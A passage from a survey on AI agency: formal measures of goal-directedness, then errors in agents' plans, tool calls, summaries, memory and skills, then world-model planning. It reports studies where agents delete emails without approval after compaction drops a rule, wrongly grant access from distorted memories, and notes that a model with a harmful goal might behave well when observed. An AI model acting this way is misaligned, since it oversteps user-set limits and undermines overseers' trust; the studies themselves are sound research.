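Osmond and Jego point out that a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and has permission to change a database has a lot. This is a good argument against rules that single out the most powerful models, such as the G7's principles for advanced AI.

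The argument works less well against the idea that autonomy comes in degrees. Osmond and Jego themselves describe autonomy as the absence of human confirmation between the model's output and the execution of a tool call. A harness can require confirmation for every call, for payments only, for payments above 100 euros, or never. The agent's autonomy differs across these cases even though the loop is the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades such arrangements by the user's role, from operator to observer.

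Osmond and Jego's own wording also relies on matters of degree. Their proposed definition of agentic AI requires "minimal human intervention", and they criticise regulators for focusing on levels 4 and 5 of a scale while overlooking agents at level 3.

The two views are compatible if a system must have a loop with tools to count as this kind of agent, and the four properties of Chan and colleagues then describe how agentic it is. The structural test alone would put a chatbot that runs two web searches in the same class as an agent that manages a company's accounts. The EU Act's reference to levels of autonomy is not mistaken, but it is incomplete, because a regulator who relies only on a scale might miss the point at which generated text starts to trigger actions.

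Osmond and Jego also overstate how much the structure constrains an agent when they write that the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, strictly limits what the agent does. A harness that refuses payments above 400 euros does set a strict limit, but an instruction in the prompt only makes some outputs more likely than others. They make this point themselves when they criticise a proposal to have agents check their own actions against treaties, which they regard as clever prompting and no real constraint.

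### Agent or device?

Osmond and Jego also object to words such as "reason" and "decide", since a language model only predicts tokens. That description is correct, but it doesn't help much in predicting which train the agent will book. Someone who assumes that the agent is trying to stay under 400 euros can make a good guess without knowing any of the model's parameters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Several mathematical definitions of agency build on this approach.

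Decision processes can't define what counts as an agent, because they describe states, actions and rewards only after someone has said which system is the agent. A thermostat, for example, fits the mathematics. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heating on or off, and the reward falls as the temperature moves away from 20 degrees.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to choose between explaining a system as a device and explaining it as an agent. An observer can explain it as a device by giving a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent by giving a goal and working out what a system pursuing that goal would do. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, since a goal of reaching the ground doesn't account for its curved path. A program that plays Go well is easier to explain as an agent, since the goal of winning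 is far shorter to state than a list of the program's parameters. The thermostat is a borderline case because both explanations are about equally simple.

If both kinds of explanation start with equal odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | y) = M_agent(y) / (M_agent(y) + M_device(y))

where y is the observed sequence of actions. M_agent(y) is the probability of that sequence averaged over the possible goals, and M_device(y) is its probability averaged over the possible rules.

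Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One explanation treats the triangle as a device that reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, while the other treats it as an agent that heads for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

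| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Changes target partway | 64.49 | 30.30 or 92.14 |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means the agent explanation is about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. The method also classifies the indirect route to the blue balloon as an agent's, so it doesn't require perfect behaviour. It gives a 92 per cent probability that a device produced the random path, although neither explanation fits that path well.

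The last row has two figures for the agent because Orseau and colleagues used two models of an agent. The path is clearly an agent's if agents can change goals, but the device explanation is better if they must keep one goal throughout. The verdict on the same path therefore depends on which assumption the observer makes.

Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. They note that an observer's initial bias fades quickly as observations accumulate if the observer starts with a Solomonoff prior, a very general assumption that favours shorter programs. But that prior also makes agents and devices harder to tell apart. A device can contain a program that simulates agents, so explaining something as a device never takes more than a fixed amount of extra program length.

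### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) find two problems with comparing explanations in this way. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too short for any explanation to compress much. The method also uses only what a system actually does, so an accident can look like a purpose. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water perfectly, but nobody would call it an agent.

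They instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would not adapt to a wider pipe, but a company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are

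going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese goes right. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, landing on its chosen side with probability 0.25, the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the ice should then go left. If it still goes right, wanting cheese doesn't explain its choice.

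A further experiment shows whether the mouse cares about its position or only about the cheese. The experimenter makes the reward independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure for finding the decisions and goals in a system, and prove that it gives the correct answer under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which real agents often don't. The experimenter must also be able to make the changes in a way the system can learn about.

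Whether a simple machine qualifies as an agent depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, an installed thermostat would still switch the device on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but a policy that no longer changes after training generally is not.

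Agents built on language models complicate this because they can respond to new information without changing their parameters. If the travel agent reads that a site's "hold" button now charges the card, it may well stop using the button. It would pass the test within that run, for changes that appear in its context.

The procedure is also relevant to the dispute about several agents. It separates agents by their goals, so when a person and a robot share a goal, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It could make the same mistake with a team of travel agents that share a goal. In another example, a learning system has one component that chooses actions and another that predicts their rewards. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in the detailed description of this system and one in a coarser description, and consider both accurate.

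### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. The goal they examine is getting the cheese. A mouse with this goal may not always succeed, so they consider every possible success rate. For each rate, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid building in other assumptions. In this case, the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability q, the success rate, whichever side the cheese is on.

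Suppose the real mouse moves towards the cheese with probability p. The average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its choices is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q equals p. A random guess gives each direction a probability of ½, and ln ½ is −0.69. Subtracting that from the best prediction gives the score:

score = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

For a mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time, the calculation is

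0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + ln 2 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms as the bit does with logarithms to base 2.

| Moves towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score for avoidance could be negative, but they keep the simpler version.

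The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Ten separate choices like this one, all correct, give 6.9 nats. This makes sense if the score measures evidence, but an agent with a long run can outscore one with a short run without pursuing its goal more strongly. Doubling all the rewards does not change the score.

The measure doesn't separate ability from effort either. An AI travel agent that books the wrong train half the time may not be pursuing the user's goal, or it may be bad at reading timetables. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the capabilities it has. It estimates a model's capabilities separately, works out how well the model could do with them, and compares that with how well it does. Most of the models it tested performed worse than their capabilities allowed.

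### Does agency depend on the observer?

All these methods require choices before any measuring starts. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from an account in which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that establishing any of these conditions requires a prior commitment, and they call the set of commitments a reference frame.

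- There are usually several reasonable places to draw the boundary. A stick may be part of the person who wields it or part of the surroundings.
- Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.
- Any system with outputs can seem to have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
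- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule does.

In the travel agent example, the language model produces text and the harness does the booking, so whether the system spends money depends on whether we count the harness as part of it.

Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that their results depend on the choice of variables, but this doesn't make the results arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists measure it without difficulty. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that someone can measure and change, and that matter for the question at hand. Once those are chosen, whether the mouse on the ice changes direction doesn't depend on what the observer would prefer.

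The comparison with physics is weak in one respect, because physicists have equations for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have no equivalent for agency. They acknowledge that they haven't defined frames precisely or proved their claim formally. Their argument shows that existing methods rely on prior choices, but it doesn't show that every choice is equally good. For example, a boundary that leaves out the harness is a poor choice for preventing unauthorised payments.

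*A Matter of Time* (2026) suggests a different reply for living things. It holds that an organism separates itself from its surroundings by maintaining its own body, before any scientist draws a boundary. On this view, the statistical boundaries that Abel and colleagues mention as one way to define a frame only redescribe a division that already exists. This reply doesn't help with the travel agent, because it has no body to maintain and people decide where the software begins and ends.

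### Which goal does it have?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples challenge the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, using a grid in which a mouse looks for cheese. If the grid has no cheese, or a stone replaces the mouse, random behaviour is as good as any other, so the system might seem to pursue the goal perfectly. In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

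These cases are weaker objections to the definition than they appear. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this may resolve the stone case. They are less sure about the black hole, but the definition gives zero there too if both directions are worth the same. Every behaviour is then equally successful, and the most random one is to choose a direction by coin toss. Assuming that the mouse has the goal therefore predicts its moves no better than chance, even if it always goes left.

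Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a zero can mislead, because in such a case it is the highest available score and every behaviour receives it. That would matter if the score measured how close a system comes to the maximum. But the score measures evidence, so a zero means that the observations give no reason to attribute the goal.

The problem of granularity, or how specifically to describe a goal, is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. The travel agent may be trying to get the user to the conference, collect two booking references, or end with a message that the user will approve. Ordinarily, all three of the agent's possible goals lead to the same bookings and the same score.

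Experiments like those Kenton and colleagues describe can help identify an agent's goal. If a test site issues a booking reference without making the booking, an agent whose goal is to arrange the journey should investigate once it learns of this, while an agent whose goal is only to obtain a reference should stop. But an experiment can distinguish only between goals that someone has thought to compare, and one can always add another condition to a goal.

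Looking inside the model doesn't remove this difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. Using both is useful because, as the paper points out, a system with a harmful goal might behave well whenever that serves the goal. A probe could expose that goal, but its designers still have to say which goals it should look for.

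Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further problem that arises when agents influence each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues define their score for a single decision-maker, which limits its use for teams of agents.

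The disagreement is partly about the word "objective". Rajcic and Søgaard say that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues, following Dennett, claim little more, since they attribute a goal only to the extent that it helps predict behaviour. Two observers with the same model and the same list of goals will calculate the same score, but the list may not contain the right goal.

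### Which parts have a formal definition?

The mathematics covers the pursuit of goals better than it covers supervision or independence.

| Part of the concept | Formal treatment | What people must choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Acting over many steps | Decision processes | The agent, its actions and its rewards |
| Pursuing a goal | Orseau and colleagues; MacDermott and colleagues | The goals to consider and a model of the environment |
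| Acting because of the consequences | Kenton and colleagues | The variables and how the system learns of changes |
| Being several agents or one | Partly, by Kenton and colleagues | The level of detail |
| Working without detailed instructions | None in these works | |
| Acting with limited supervision | None in these works | |

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from mice and triangles in small grids, where a researcher can list every goal and calculate the best move. An AI travel agent has far more possible actions and must deal with other people and companies. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests language models directly, which is closer to real use, but it measures whether a model makes full use of its abilities on a given task, not whether the system as a whole is agentic.

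Most definitions of agentic AI depend on qualities that have no standard measure. Supervision, for example, could be measured as the share of tool calls that a person approves, but approving one large payment may matter more than approving a hundred searches. There is also no formula for combining goal-directedness, planning, supervision and impact into one number, and no agreed point at which a system becomes agentic.

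The useful cut-off for calling a system agentic depends on its purpose, so better mathematics wouldn't settle where to put it. A catalogue of agents needs a cut-off that keeps the list manageable, while an engineer may care only about whether the system runs in a loop. A regulator concerned about unapproved payments can write and apply a rule about software that makes payments, without deciding whether the software is agentic.

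## What agents generate for their own use

Most of what a generative model produces inside an agent never reaches the user. In the conference trip example, the model wrote only its last message for a person. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that intermediate products such as plans, tool calls and memory updates can directly affect real outcomes.

Models sometimes make up details, and the effect depends on how the agent uses them. Suppose a model invents a booking site's reference number for a hotel. In an itinerary, the number is a wrong line of text. In a tool call, the booking fails, or goes to a different hotel if the number happens to exist. In a saved note, the number can mislead the agent when it plans the user's next trip.

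| Content | What the model works from | What uses it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The goal and what is known so far | The model, in later steps | Too much work, or a wrong assumption |
| Tool call | The context and the tool definitions | The harness | Correct format, wrong values |
| Program code | The same | The software that runs it | It crashes, or repeats one mistake many times |
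| Message to another agent | The sender's plan | The other agent | Too vague |
| Summary | Older context | The model, in place of the original | A missing rule |
| Note or skill | Earlier runs | Later runs | A guess recorded as a fact |
| Check | A draft and the request | The model or the harness | The same error as in the draft |
| Finished product | The whole run | The user | It looks sound but rests on an earlier mistake |

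### Plans and sub-goals

A plan breaks the goal into sub-goals, such as finding the conference dates, choosing a train and booking a room with the remaining money. The model rereads the plan as it works. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that saves its plan to memory before doing anything else, because the harness cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.

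Models are poor at judging how much work a task needs. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 helper agents for simple questions, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic then wrote rules into the prompt. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research gets more than ten agents.

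### Tool calls and constrained generation

A tool call names a tool and gives a value for each of its fields, usually in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data. One missing bracket can make the call unusable. Constrained generation prevents this. Before drawing each token, the software works out which tokens the format allows, gives all the others a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

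P_C(s | c) = P(s | c) × 1[s ∈ V] / Z

where s is a possible next token, c is everything before it, and P is the model's own probability. V is the set of allowed tokens, and 1[s ∈ V] equals 1 if s is in that set and 0 if it isn't. Z is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the user needs a room for two nights and the agent is filling in a field that accepts only digits. The model considers three tokens:

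| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 |
| two | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29 |

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that any call the model completes this way has a valid form, but the guarantee doesn't cover the content. In the example, the wrong answer, 1, also became more likely, and the booking site will accept it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that the model may never finish its output, even with this guarantee.

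Nguyen and colleagues prove that the constraint can't make the right answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format permits that answer. Each step divides the probability of an allowed token by Z, which is at most 1. But a format can exclude the right answer, as when a price field accepts only whole numbers and the fare is 159.50 euros.

Token-by-token constraints can raise the probability of some wrong answers more than that of the right one, because the software checks only whether the next token is allowed. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4 as the first token, and the format allows both. After B, every continuation is valid, but after A, the valid ones have a combined probability of only 0.1. If the software generated whole outputs and threw away the invalid ones, A would begin 13 per cent of the rest. With token-by-token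 constraints, A still begins 60 per cent of outputs, and the model then has to produce a continuation to which it assigned a low probability.

Several earlier studies found that strict formats made models reason less accurately. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of that loss to comparisons in which the prompt and the output format changed along with the constraint. When they kept both the same, constrained generation matched or beat unconstrained generation on small and medium-sized open models. A constraint can still prevent an agent from calling its tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes agents whose tool calls begin with special tags. If the software is enforcing a JSON format for the answer, the agent can't generate those tags.

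An API request written by a model can be valid in form but wrong in content. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) turned the technical specifications of Slack, Google Calendar and two other services into constraints on the models' output. On 395 synthetic tasks, the constraints eliminated every illegal address, method and argument, but on average only 28 per cent of complete requests were correct, or 57 per cent when the models received the right address in advance. Most of the models were older open ones, so current agents should do better, but the constraints still can't ensure that a request contains the meeting time the user wanted.

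*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models could extract facts from documents into a fixed JSON structure. The models nearly always got the structure right, but the best one gave exactly the right value only 83.0 per cent of the time on text passages and 23.7 per cent on long meeting transcripts. In one case, a model listed someone as an "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". The results probably understate what a current agent can do, because the scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could.

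### Program code as an action

Instead of a single tool call, the model can write a short program that calls several tools. The harness runs it and returns whatever it prints, or an error message. For the conference trip, one program could compare all twelve combinations of train and room:

```
for train in search_trains("Brussels", "12 May"):
    for room in search_rooms("Brussels", "12 May"):
        total = train.price + room.price
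        if total < 400:
            print(train.id, room.id, total)
```

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) called this approach CodeAct and compared it with tool calls in JSON and in plain text. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 per cent of the tasks with code, 53.7 per cent with text and 52.4 per cent with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns per task when using code. Most of the open models solved fewer than 5 per cent in any format, so their results are of little use for comparing the formats. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to loops and stored variables, and to the large amount of code in the models' training data.

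In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared code with JSON again, on 14 newer models and 309 tasks. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the models, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 20 to 27 points because their code crashed when they wrote the two characters "\n" where the program needed a real line break.

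The tools in this test were stand-ins that only recorded the model's calls. When one call depended on the result of another, the model had to work out that result from its own knowledge. The scores therefore show how well models write calls, but are weaker evidence of whether they would complete a real task.

Code can also repeat a mistake. A wrong tool call might book one unwanted room, but a loop with the same error could book four before the model receives any result.

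### Messages to other agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes another's instructions. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides up a question, sends each part to a helper with its own context window, and combines the answers. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. It did especially well on questions with many independent parts, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

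Anthropic reports that, compared with a chat, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2 per cent gain therefore doesn't show that dividing the work is better than giving one agent the same number of tokens, although separate context windows do make it possible to use more tokens at once.

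Messages between agents often fail because they are too vague. When the lead agent in Anthropic's system sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one helper investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each helper an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. In 2025, most programming was less suited to being divided this way than research, because its parts depend more on each other.

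### Summaries that replace older context

Compaction lets a run continue when the context window is nearly full. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested it on 100 programming tasks with a 27-billion-parameter model. In long sessions, compaction raised the solve rate by 12.3 percentage points, but the gain disappeared when time was short.

Summaries tend to keep an agent's task but leave out the rules for carrying it out. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, which replaced earlier context with a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved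 deletions from 30 to 13.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in stronger models. For two models with million-token context windows, compacting earlier and more often barely changed their scores on long tasks. One set of tasks asked the agent to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. Each new summary was based on the last, so a lost rule rarely came back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

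The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the context. The same difference appeared in 44 real programming sessions, where summaries lost 6 per cent of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of their instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of their instructions on what to leave alone.

Overall, 81 per cent of the instructions in these sessions were kept, whereas the summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17 per cent on average. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, and their test was harder than a normal session because they inserted a single rule into about 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated material. They also found that more than 90 per cent of the rules were kept when a separate program extracted them and added them to each summary.

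A summary can also make it hard to tell a plan from a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. If the summary includes "the 8:05 train is the best option", the agent can't tell afterwards whether that came from a timetable or from its own earlier guess. The paper proposes comparing each entry with the original history before discarding the history, and removing entries that it doesn't support.

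### Notes and skills for later runs

Some agents write notes that they keep after a run ends, such as facts about the user or lessons from earlier tasks. Omission is again the most common error. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trained a model to update such notes more reliably, but 8.08 per cent of the model's updates still left out something important, and 0.14 per cent distorted a fact.

Even a rare distortion can matter, because later runs may act on it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. Both rewrote a casual remark, that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, as a definite statement that Alice was an administrator. Kwon then gave different wordings of the claim to agents controlling access to a system that Alice was only entitled to view. With the definite wording, all five models wrongly granted access on 81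 per cent of requests. With "probably", two Claude models never did so, and the other three did on 24 to 40 per cent. A travel-booking agent could similarly turn "I think that hotel lets you cancel" into a cancellation policy. Kwon's scenarios are small and artificial, so the difference between the wordings is more informative than the exact rates.

Notes about how to do a task can get worse as the agent revises them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let four agents manage their own notes while working through a long series of ARC-AGI puzzles. The table gives the agents' accuracy in per cent.

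| Model | No notes | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved at first and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above its starting point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the rewriting. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 had the correct solutions available every time it updated its notes. Even so, its average accuracy on 33 puzzles it could solve without notes fell from 58.5 to 38.5 per cent after ten rounds. The model merged lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Simply keeping records of earlier attempts worked about as well as condensing them into lessons, but the records eventually outgrow the context window.

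A skill is a more structured kind of note, a folder of instructions and sometimes ready-made programs that the harness offers to an agent for a certain type of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 87 tasks to compare skills written by experts with skills that agents wrote for themselves. The figures are pass rates in per cent.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Expert skills |
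|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Bad advice explains only part of the poor results. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs of Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills. In one Claude Code task, the agent used up the run writing the skill before it had delivered an answer.

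When an agent did use its own skill, it could follow a wrong assumption without question. One skill stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a program to convert them. In both runs, the agent used the program and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the grading to accept millimetres as well, so the task may have been ambiguous.

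### The finished product

The document, image or program that the user receives draws on everything the agent generated before it. When it fails, it typically looks finished but depends on an earlier mistake that the user never saw. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early research agents tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources. Automated evaluations had missed this. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, and a separate agent now matches each report's claims to their supporting sources. Matching claims to sources makes a report easier to check, but a citation can be accurate even when the source is poor.

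### Checking the work

An agent can check its own output by having the model compare a draft with the request and write corrections. The check may repeat the original mistake, since the same model is working from much the same information. *OpenSkill* (2026) gave agents a five-step procedure for writing skills, which included rereading the task and confirming that the skill covered every requirement. With these skills, the agents passed 30.7 per cent of the tasks, about the same as without them.

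More structured checks can help. In *SkillAxe*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) had models assess their own skills without an answer key, on specific points such as whether an agent uses the skill at the right time and follows its instructions. The models then revised the skills, which raised pass rates by 28 per cent relative to unrevised skills and closed between 47 and 67 per cent of the gap to human-written ones. The first draft of a self-written skill is therefore a poor guide to how useful it can become.

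Agents also have an advantage over systems that only write text, because they can often test what they generate. In CodeAct, models used error messages to correct their own programs. Anthropic had an agent use a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrite the description to avoid the failures it encountered. Agents that later used the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time.

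An agent can test its output against its environment only if a wrong output would produce a different result from a correct one. The agent also needs that result before it does something it can't undo. A booking site will reject an invented hotel number that matches no hotel, but it will accept one that belongs to another hotel. To catch that error, the agent has to look up the name of the hotel with that number before paying.

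A check on text an agent has written must also use a source other than that text, because rereading a saved note doesn't show whether it is true. In Kwon's experiments, telling agents to distrust their memory made them refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory to consult, they made the right decision every time. However, that directory was always accurate, and real ones often aren't.

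Some mistakes produce no error message. If the agent's summary has dropped the user's wish for a refundable fare, the railway will still sell the agent a non-refundable ticket and send a normal confirmation.

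## Simulating scenarios before acting

Before acting, an agent can use a world model to predict how its environment would respond to a given action. For example, the agent can compare possible purchases on a booking site before paying, even though the site confirms a purchase only after payment. A written plan lists the agent's intended actions but doesn't predict their results.

### How a generative model predicts outcomes

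A generative model works as a world model when it is given the current state and a proposed action and describes the next state. The description can be a sentence ("the site shows a field for the guest's name"), a whole web page, a video frame or a list of numbers that summarises a frame.

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities of the next state, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), so the world model supplies an estimate. The agent can draw many possible futures from this estimate without touching the environment:

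```
repeat:
    options = propose(goal, history)

    for each action in options:
        futures = simulate(history, action)   # several possible futures
        value[action] = average score of the futures

    best = the option with the highest value
    result = execute(best)                    # the only real action
    history = history + best + result

    if the goal is met or a limit is reached:
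        stop
```

The rule for choosing the action is

a* = argmaxₐ (1/M) Σ R(τᵢ)

where argmaxₐ picks the action a with the highest value, M is the number of simulated futures for each action, τᵢ is the i-th future that begins with a, and R(τᵢ) is its return, or total score. With enough futures, the average approaches the expected return according to the world model, which may differ from the expected return in reality. Each future can cover one step or many. In either case the agent executes only the first action and then plans again from the real result, an approach that engineers call model predictive control.

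### Refundable or non-refundable?

Suppose the user going to the conference hasn't said which kind of ticket to buy. A refundable return ticket costs 160 euros and a non-refundable one 110. The world model puts the chance that the user's plans will change at 20 per cent, in which case a replacement ticket costs 180 euros. These figures are invented.

| Ticket | Cost if plans stay the same (80%) | Cost if plans change (20%) | Expected cost |
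|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable | 160 | 180 | 164 |
| Non-refundable | 110 | 290 | 146 |

On expected cost alone, the agent should buy the non-refundable ticket. But the hotel room costs another 210 euros, so a change of plans would bring the trip's total to 500 euros with that ticket, over the user's limit of 400. With the refundable ticket, the total would be 390. If the score adds a penalty of 200 euros for breaking the limit, the non-refundable ticket's expected cost rises to 146 + 0.2 × 200 = 186 euros, and the refundable ticket is the better choice.

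The choice also depends on the predicted chance of a change, p. The expected cost is 160 + 20p for the refundable ticket and 110 + 380p for the non-refundable one, and the two are equal when p is about 14 per cent. If the world model predicts a 10 per cent chance when the true chance is 20 per cent, the agent will do the arithmetic correctly but buy the non-refundable ticket, which has the higher expected cost.

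### Language models that simulate their own actions

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), Hao, Gu and colleagues used a single language model both to suggest actions and to predict their results. They tested the method, called RAP, on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player moves up to five blocks into required stacks. They used one prompt to have the model evaluate possible moves and another to have it describe the blocks after a move.

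RAP explores imagined moves with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that builds a tree of possible futures. In each state s, the search follows the move a that maximises

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of the move, N(s) is how often the search has visited the state, N(s, a) is how often it has tried the move there, and w sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for moves the search has rarely tried, so it doesn't commit too early to the first promising idea. When an imagined plan ends, the search updates Q for every move in it.

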